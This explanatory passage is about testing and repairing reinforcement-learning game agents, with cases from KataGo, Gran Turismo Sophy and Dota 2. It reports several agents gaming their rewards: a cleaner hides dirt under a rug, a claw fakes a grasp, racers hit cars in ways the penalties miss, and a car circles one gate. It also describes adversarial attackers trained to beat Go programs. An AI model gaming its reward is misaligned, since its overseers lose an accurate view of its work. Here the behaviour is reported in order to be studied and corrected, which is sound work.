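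Researchers have also tried other networks. *ResTNet* (2024) combines a transformer with a conventional design, and the paper reports that this greatly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had been 70.44%. An attacker trained against the new network would be a more demanding test, because KataGo had also learned to resist the original attacker but then lost to retrained ones.

KataGo is now being trained with new transformer models, and an update of 15 September 2026 on its training website describes the training as fast and healthy. The attacks in the table were on earlier networks, so their win rates may not apply to the current ones. But Tseng and colleagues' experiment shows that switching to a transformer is not enough to remove the weakness, so the current networks may still have it.

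### A test plan for one game

In an invented game, two players on a grid race to pick up a key and carry it to a door. A player can steal the key by touching whoever holds it. The player who opens the door gets a reward of +1, and the opponent gets −1. After 20 days of self-play training, the agent wins 90% of its games against a fixed scripted opponent.

The designer begins by listing facts that always went together in training, then plans a change to separate each pair:

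| What the agent should use | What coincided with it in training | Changed game | Sign of a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key's position | The key was always in the top half | Put the key in the bottom half | The agent searches the top half first |
| The key's shape | The key was the only yellow object | Make the key blue and add a yellow lamp | The agent goes to the lamp |
| The key itself | The opponent always ran towards the key | Make the opponent stand still | The agent waits or goes to the opponent |
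| The door's position | The door was always in the right wall | Put the door in the left wall | The agent carries the key to the right wall |
| Whether it already has a key | There was only one key | Add a second key | The agent collects both before going to the door |

Each changed game should differ from the original in only one of these ways. For example, if the designer moves the key or the door, the distances should stay the same. A script that follows the intended rule should play every version first, to confirm that the change hasn't made the game harder. A second script that ignores the cue being tested gives the baseline. If that script wins 60% of games by accident, a 62% win rate is almost no evidence that the agent uses the cue.

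The designer should set the pass marks before running the tests. One reasonable mark is 340 wins in 400 games of each version, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 81% to 88%, so it would rule out a drop from 90% to below 80%. The agent should win at least 90% of games against a motionless opponent, because those games are easier. The program should also count how often each sign of a wrong rule appears, because an agent can follow a wrong rule and still win. A limit of 5% of games would allow for some clumsy play. If the designer plans to train more agents with the same method, they should test agents trained from several seeds.

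Next, the designer freezes the agent and trains an opponent against it for five days, a quarter of the agent's own training time. This would roughly match the largest share of computation that Tseng and colleagues report for an attacker, 26%. The agent passes if the best opponent wins no more than 10% of 400 games. An opponent that does better should also play the simple script. If it beats the agent but loses to the script, it has found a specific weakness, but if it beats both, it may just be a stronger player.

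A search that takes less compute can come first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where an agent plays badly, without the need to train an opponent. In this game, such a search might vary the walls and starting positions.

After any correction, the designer should train a new opponent, because the Go experiments showed that beating the old one proves little. It also helps to keep a few changed games out of further training and use them only for a final test. Blüml and colleagues warn that if their set of changed games becomes popular, agents could overfit to it.

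### What passing leaves unproved

The plan covers only the cues that someone listed. Nobody knew that Pong agents were relying on the opponent's paddle until people examined an agent whose decision process they could read. Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults that appear only when two changes are combined. The plan tests only six of the 32 possible combinations of the five changes: the original game and each change on its own. Testing all 32 would take 12,800 games, which is practical if the game runs quickly.

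A mistake that never appears in 400 games could still occur in about 0.75% of games, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a commercial game is played 100,000 times a day, the mistake could occur in about 750 of those games.

An agent that withstands one attacker may still have weaknesses that another search would find. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the attacker won relatively few games against the defender it had trained to beat, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The attacker from the final round then beat all the defenders, including those three. KataGo had also been public since 2019 and was used by many enthusiasts and professionals, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

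## Correcting the behaviour

Even when designers know why an agent misbehaves, they usually have to change something outside the network, such as the reward, the game or the training opponents, and train again, because they can't rewrite the faulty rule directly. Any of these changes can also alter behaviour that was fine before.

### Why a new penalty changes other behaviour

Training compares whole ways of playing by their total reward, so a new penalty can affect behaviour that it doesn't mention. Suppose a racing agent can drive in four ways, and the designer adds a penalty for each collision:

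| Way of driving | Reward before the penalty | Collisions per race | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 3 | Return, penalty of 10 | Return, penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a way past other cars | 20 | 3 | 17 | 11 | −10 | −70 |
| Pass only when there is room | 17 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 7 | −13 |
| Follow the car ahead | 12 | 0.2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Pull over, wait, then drive alone | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

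A collision penalty of 1 is too small to stop the agent from forcing its way past other cars. A penalty of 3 produces the driving the designer wants. With a penalty of 10, the agent earns the most reward by never overtaking, and with 30 it earns the most by pulling over. The designer only wanted fewer collisions, but most collisions happen during overtaking, so a large penalty discourages overtaking too.

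The right penalty also depends on the agent's skill. Careful passing is the best choice for penalties between 1.5 and 6.25. If the agent learns to pass with half as many collisions, that range widens to between 1.2 and about 16.7, and a penalty of 10 no longer makes it timid.

### Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that learned to race against top players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its main reward was for distance covered along the track. This alone didn't teach it to race, because an agent behind a fast car could follow it and collect reward without risking a crash. The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents. A matching penalty for losing ground kept the agent from building up reward by passing the same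 car repeatedly.

Collisions were harder to deal with. Human judges, called stewards, penalise drivers for unfair contact, but the rules are vague and depend on the circumstances. The game registered when two cars touched but not who was to blame.

In early tests, the reward penalised every collision, and the agent sometimes braked or gave way when opponents came near. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team then demonstrated the effect by training an agent with a very large penalty. That agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and drove on alone.

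The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The team had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand. With every set of rules, the agent found a way to hit other cars without a penalty. In a test race just over a week before a public match in July 2021, agents crashed into opponents to push them aside. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify such agents.

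The team settled on three penalties added together. The first was a small penalty for any contact. The second, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the difference in speed, so it was 25 times as large at a difference of 10 km/h as at 2 km/h. The third applied on the fastest track, to collisions that were probably the agent's own fault. The small penalty meant that every collision reduced the reward, even if the rules about blame missed it. The other two could be large without making the agent avoid opponents altogether.

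The human team won the July match by 86 points to 70, and the agents won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Between the matches, Wurman and colleagues changed the reward, but they also enlarged the network and improved the training and the opponents used in it, so the two scores don't show how much the new reward helped. In a more direct test of the reward, they removed parts of the collision penalty and trained new agents, which test drivers and stewards judged much too unsportsmanlike.

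Penalties can also have welcome side effects. Without the penalty for leaving the course, agents left it more often and drove slower laps.

### Changing the opponents and the practice

The choice of training opponents also affected how the agent drove around other cars. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Those that raced only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that raced accident-prone agents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Those that raced a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best at both avoiding collisions and staying competitive.

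An agent can practise some skills only when its opponents behave in a particular way. If the car ahead always keeps to the right on a straight, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on that side. Wurman and colleagues therefore added short practice scenarios with scripted opponents. On the fastest track, they also saved the moments just before an agent lost control in a test and used them as starting points for more training.

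Training an agent more on one skill can make it forget another. In one project, random variation in how often each scenario appeared in the training data was enough to make the agent lose skills it had already learned. Giving each scenario a fixed share of every training batch reduced the problem.

Even so, the agent kept changing after its overall results had levelled off. One saved version might overtake slightly better than the last but take a tight bend slightly worse. The team tested many saved versions, raced the best against one another and asked test drivers for their opinions. For the October race on the fastest track, the team used one version for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one after that. The leading agent still collided with a human driver near the start and fell to last place, though it recovered to win.

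Choosing another saved version of the agent is a quick repair because it needs no new training, whereas training a new agent to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days with 21 PlayStations. It only works if one of the saved versions already behaves well. Designers should also repeat the final tests on the chosen version, because the best result among many is partly luck.

### Changing the game or blocking an action

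Some faults require a change to the game, such as the walls that OpenAI put around its hide-and-seek arena. A designer can also forbid a particular behaviour with a *hard constraint*, for example by removing an action from the agent's choices or ending the game, whereas a penalty only makes the behaviour less rewarding.

Osei tried to correct the cleaning agent that hid dirt under a rug. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt that disappeared from the sensor's view. Osei added a penalty of 2 for each patch the agent covered and for a patch it was still carrying when time ran out, so covering a patch now earned 1 − 2 = −1. With a penalty of 0.5, covering a patch would still have earned 0.5, and the agent would probably have kept doing it.

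The agent also needed help to discover the longer process of delivering dirt to the bin. Osei recorded 20 games played by a script that always used the bin, and drew half of every training batch from them. The results were:

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Patches hidden | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor score was the same before and after the repair, so a designer watching only that score would not have known the repair had any effect.

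Osei writes that the repaired agent no longer abandoned any dirt, but the paper's own figures contradict this. The agent can clear a patch from the sensor's view by delivering it, hiding it or still carrying it at the end, so

patches cleared = patches delivered + patches penalised

For the repaired agent, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. It hid nothing, so it must have picked up one patch and never delivered it.

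The study doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because Osei also added the recorded games and increased the training from 500 games to 800. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the recorded games and the agent's deliveries fell back towards zero, which suggests that the penalty was not enough by itself. Osei tested the agents on a single layout.

The experiment used no hard constraint, but Osei proposes one. The program could block actions or end the game once the agent has hidden or abandoned K patches. The equation then guarantees that the agent delivers at least the number of patches it clears minus K. If K is 0, an agent that clears three patches must have delivered all three. But an agent that does nothing also satisfies the constraint, so the reward still has to make the work worthwhile.

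Designers can also use handwritten rules for some decisions instead of training the network to make them. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent bought items this way, for example, and programmers can edit such rules directly. But an agent may play badly if a new rule removes an action it has learned to rely on, so it may need further training with the rule in place.

### Continuing training or starting again

Retraining an agent from scratch after every change is expensive, so OpenAI kept training the same Dota 2 agent for ten months while making more than twenty major changes to the network, the agent's observations and actions, or the version of the game. Berner and colleagues call this method *surgery*. It aims to change the network without losing what the agent has learned.

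Suppose part of a network calculates 0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold, and the designers want the agent to observe a timer as well. They can add the timer with a weight of 0, which leaves the result unchanged at first, and training can then change the weight if the timer is useful. But when OpenAI doubled the size of its network's memory, it used small random weights, because with weights of zero the added parts would all have learned the same thing. It made the random weights as large as it could without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

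Giving the agent control of a new action could also lower its skill. A script originally decided when to use *buyback*, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI let the network decide in every game at once, it made worse choices than the script. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The team learned to introduce such changes in a few games at first and slowly increase the share to 100%.

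Surgery could add parts to the network more easily than remove them. An abandoned experiment with team spirit had left behind the 128 numbers that a team member later improved by setting them to zero. The agent also kept receiving some obsolete observations, which the program set to constant values.

After the original agent beat the world champions, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. The training took two months and about 20% of the computation used for the original's updates. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original.

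OpenAI estimates that twenty fresh starts of two months each would have taken 40 months, so surgery saved a great deal of time. But the original agent, trained with surgery, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Surgery may not fully explain the gap, because the original agent also trained under experimental settings for months, while Rerun benefited from what the team had learned. For a game that is still changing, a sensible plan is to continue training during development and start again once the design is settled, if the budget allows.

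Continued training can also be slow to remove a habit, because the agent rarely tries the alternative. Suppose an agent makes the habitual choice with probability 0.99 at each of three decisions, and earns more reward only if it chooses differently at all three. It will try the better route about once in a million games. The designer may need to encourage more exploration or start some games partway along that route. An agent trained from scratch starts without the habit, but it has to relearn everything else.

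### Letting people judge the behaviour

People can often recognise the behaviour they want even if they can't write a reward for it. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a method for such cases in 2017. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two short clips of the agent. A second network learns from these choices to predict reward, and the agent trains on the predicted reward.

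The reward network usually learns by treating the difference between two clips' total rewards, R_A and R_B, as a prediction of which clip the person will choose:

probability of choosing A = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the network gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the two totals.

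The simulated claw that only seemed to grasp an object came from this work. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on camera, people comparing them will choose each about half the time, and the reward network will learn to value them equally. The agent then gets no extra reward for learning the real grasp, which is harder. More comparisons from the same angle wouldn't help, but the depth cues OpenAI added did.

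Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of comparison to change an agent's style. The agent had learned to reach a target quickly but dragged itself along the walls, which would look odd in a game. A handwritten penalty for being near walls could make it stay too far from them. With poorly balanced rewards, the agent went to the spot farthest from any wall and ignored the target.

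The researchers started with the trained agent and needed 50 comparisons to give it a more natural path. At ten seconds each, that is about eight minutes of a designer's time. They expect more complex games and styles to need more comparisons. They also acted as the designer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would suit people in a studio.

The designer also had to decide how much speed to give up for style. Microsoft Research had the designer set a minimum task reward instead of adjusting weights, the usual method. If the agent starts with a task reward of 150 and the designer sets a minimum of 110, the program gives style its full weight at 150, half at 130 and none at 110. When the researchers set the minimum at 150, the agent could not give up speed for style and stayed close to the walls.

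Microsoft Research added the style reward as potential-based shaping and reports that this made training more successful. In theory, such a reward gives an agent no lasting reason to sacrifice task reward, but these agents did sacrifice some. The change in behaviour may have come from conditions the theory doesn't cover, such as limited training or a potential that kept changing. A designer who wants a style to last should make it part of the goal and decide explicitly how much task reward to give up for it.

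### Letting a language model adjust the reward

Language models can do some of the trial and error in designing rewards. Eureka (2023) used a language model to write reward code and improve it over several rounds, but it needed access to the game's source code. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) used a language model only to choose the weights of reward components that engineers had already written for a racing game.

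The parts of the reward covered speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following a set path. OpenAI's o3 model, which much stronger models have since overtaken, received a description of the game and the goal of driving fast without leaving the track. It proposed weights for these parts, and the researchers trained an agent with them. The model then received figures such as the success rate and average speed, and proposed new weights. A human expert did the same task with the same written information, and neither the expert nor the model could watch the car.

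| Attempt | Laps completed, language model | Laps completed, human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Revision 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| Revision 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Revision 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| Revision 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| Revision 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model improved much faster at first, but the expert's best agent left the road in 6.4% of races, compared with 14.8% for the model's best agent, and their lap times were almost the same. With the expert's last revision, 52% of races ran out of time. A studio should keep every version and use the best one, not the latest, whoever adjusts the weights.

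The comparison involved one expert and one racing task. Each percentage comes from 250 test races, but training also varies from run to run, so some of the changes between revisions may be due to chance.

The method also can't repair a reward that lacks a necessary part. If nothing in the reward concerned collisions, the car wouldn't learn to avoid them, whatever the weights. The model could miss unwanted behaviour that didn't affect the figures it received. Rewards from language models can also contain loopholes, as with the hallucinating NetHack agent. One safeguard is to have the model supply a potential function instead, as in the 2026 work on potential-based shaping.

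### What game makers need

A commercial game needs more than an agent that wins. Jacob and colleagues interviewed 17 people from large studios, independent studios and industrial research labs, and seven stressed that designers need control over how characters behave. One designer had to ask an engineer for most changes even to a scripted character, and a neural network could make designers more dependent on engineers.

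Slow training makes an agent's behaviour harder to control. Commercial games often can't run faster than normal speed without disrupting their physics. One engineer's first agent could collect only five samples per second and needed millions, so a single experiment would have taken weeks. Bugs in unfinished versions of a game, such as attacks that didn't work, also blocked training.

Studios also change their games after the characters are finished. One team put a huge monster on a map designed for small creatures, where it stood still because it couldn't reach the player. The developers added a script that moved the monster away to lure the player out. For a learned agent, the same change might require more training and then another round of tests.

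Those tests take time because people have to judge much of the behaviour by watching or playing. Professional testers may report unusual but desirable behaviour as a bug. For one designer, the most important question was "Is it fun?", and a win rate doesn't measure fun. Two developers found it harder to make a good opponent for beginners than for experienced players. Agents also have to run quickly. One developer had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware.

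These needs are easier to meet when a network has a limited job. Electronic Arts, for example, used a small network to replace the rules that positioned the goalkeeper in its football game. Developers can then measure one skill, retrain the network when that skill goes wrong, and keep the rest of the character in code they can edit.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Likely cause | Repair to try | What to check afterwards |
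|---|---|---|
| A code fault or an unsuitable setting | Fix it and retrain with the same reward | Whether several seeds improve |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Change the reward and recalculate the returns of good and bad games | Behaviour that the changed term doesn't mention |
| The parts of the reward are right but badly balanced | Adjust the weights, perhaps with a language model | Habits missing from the summary figures |
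| People can recognise the right behaviour but can't describe it | Learn a reward from their comparisons | Whether they can see the difference that matters |
| A fault in the game | Repair the game and retrain | Whether the agent can learn the intended behaviour |
| Training was too uniform | Vary the levels, opponents or starting positions | Skills the agent already had |
| One action is never acceptable | Block it or hand the decision to a script | Whether the agent stops trying or finds another route |
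| The game's rules have changed | Continue training and introduce the change gradually | Old habits, and whether a fresh agent does better |
| Only some saved versions misbehave | Choose another version | Results on tests that played no part in the choice |

Blocking an unwanted behaviour without changing the reward that causes it may only move the problem. The racing car that circles through one gate, for example, does so because it earns a reward on every pass. If a script stopped it from turning round there, it could learn to circle through the next gate instead. Rewarding each gate only once removes the incentive to circle through any of them. If the car has already practised circling for millions of games, training a new agent may be quicker than retraining the old one.
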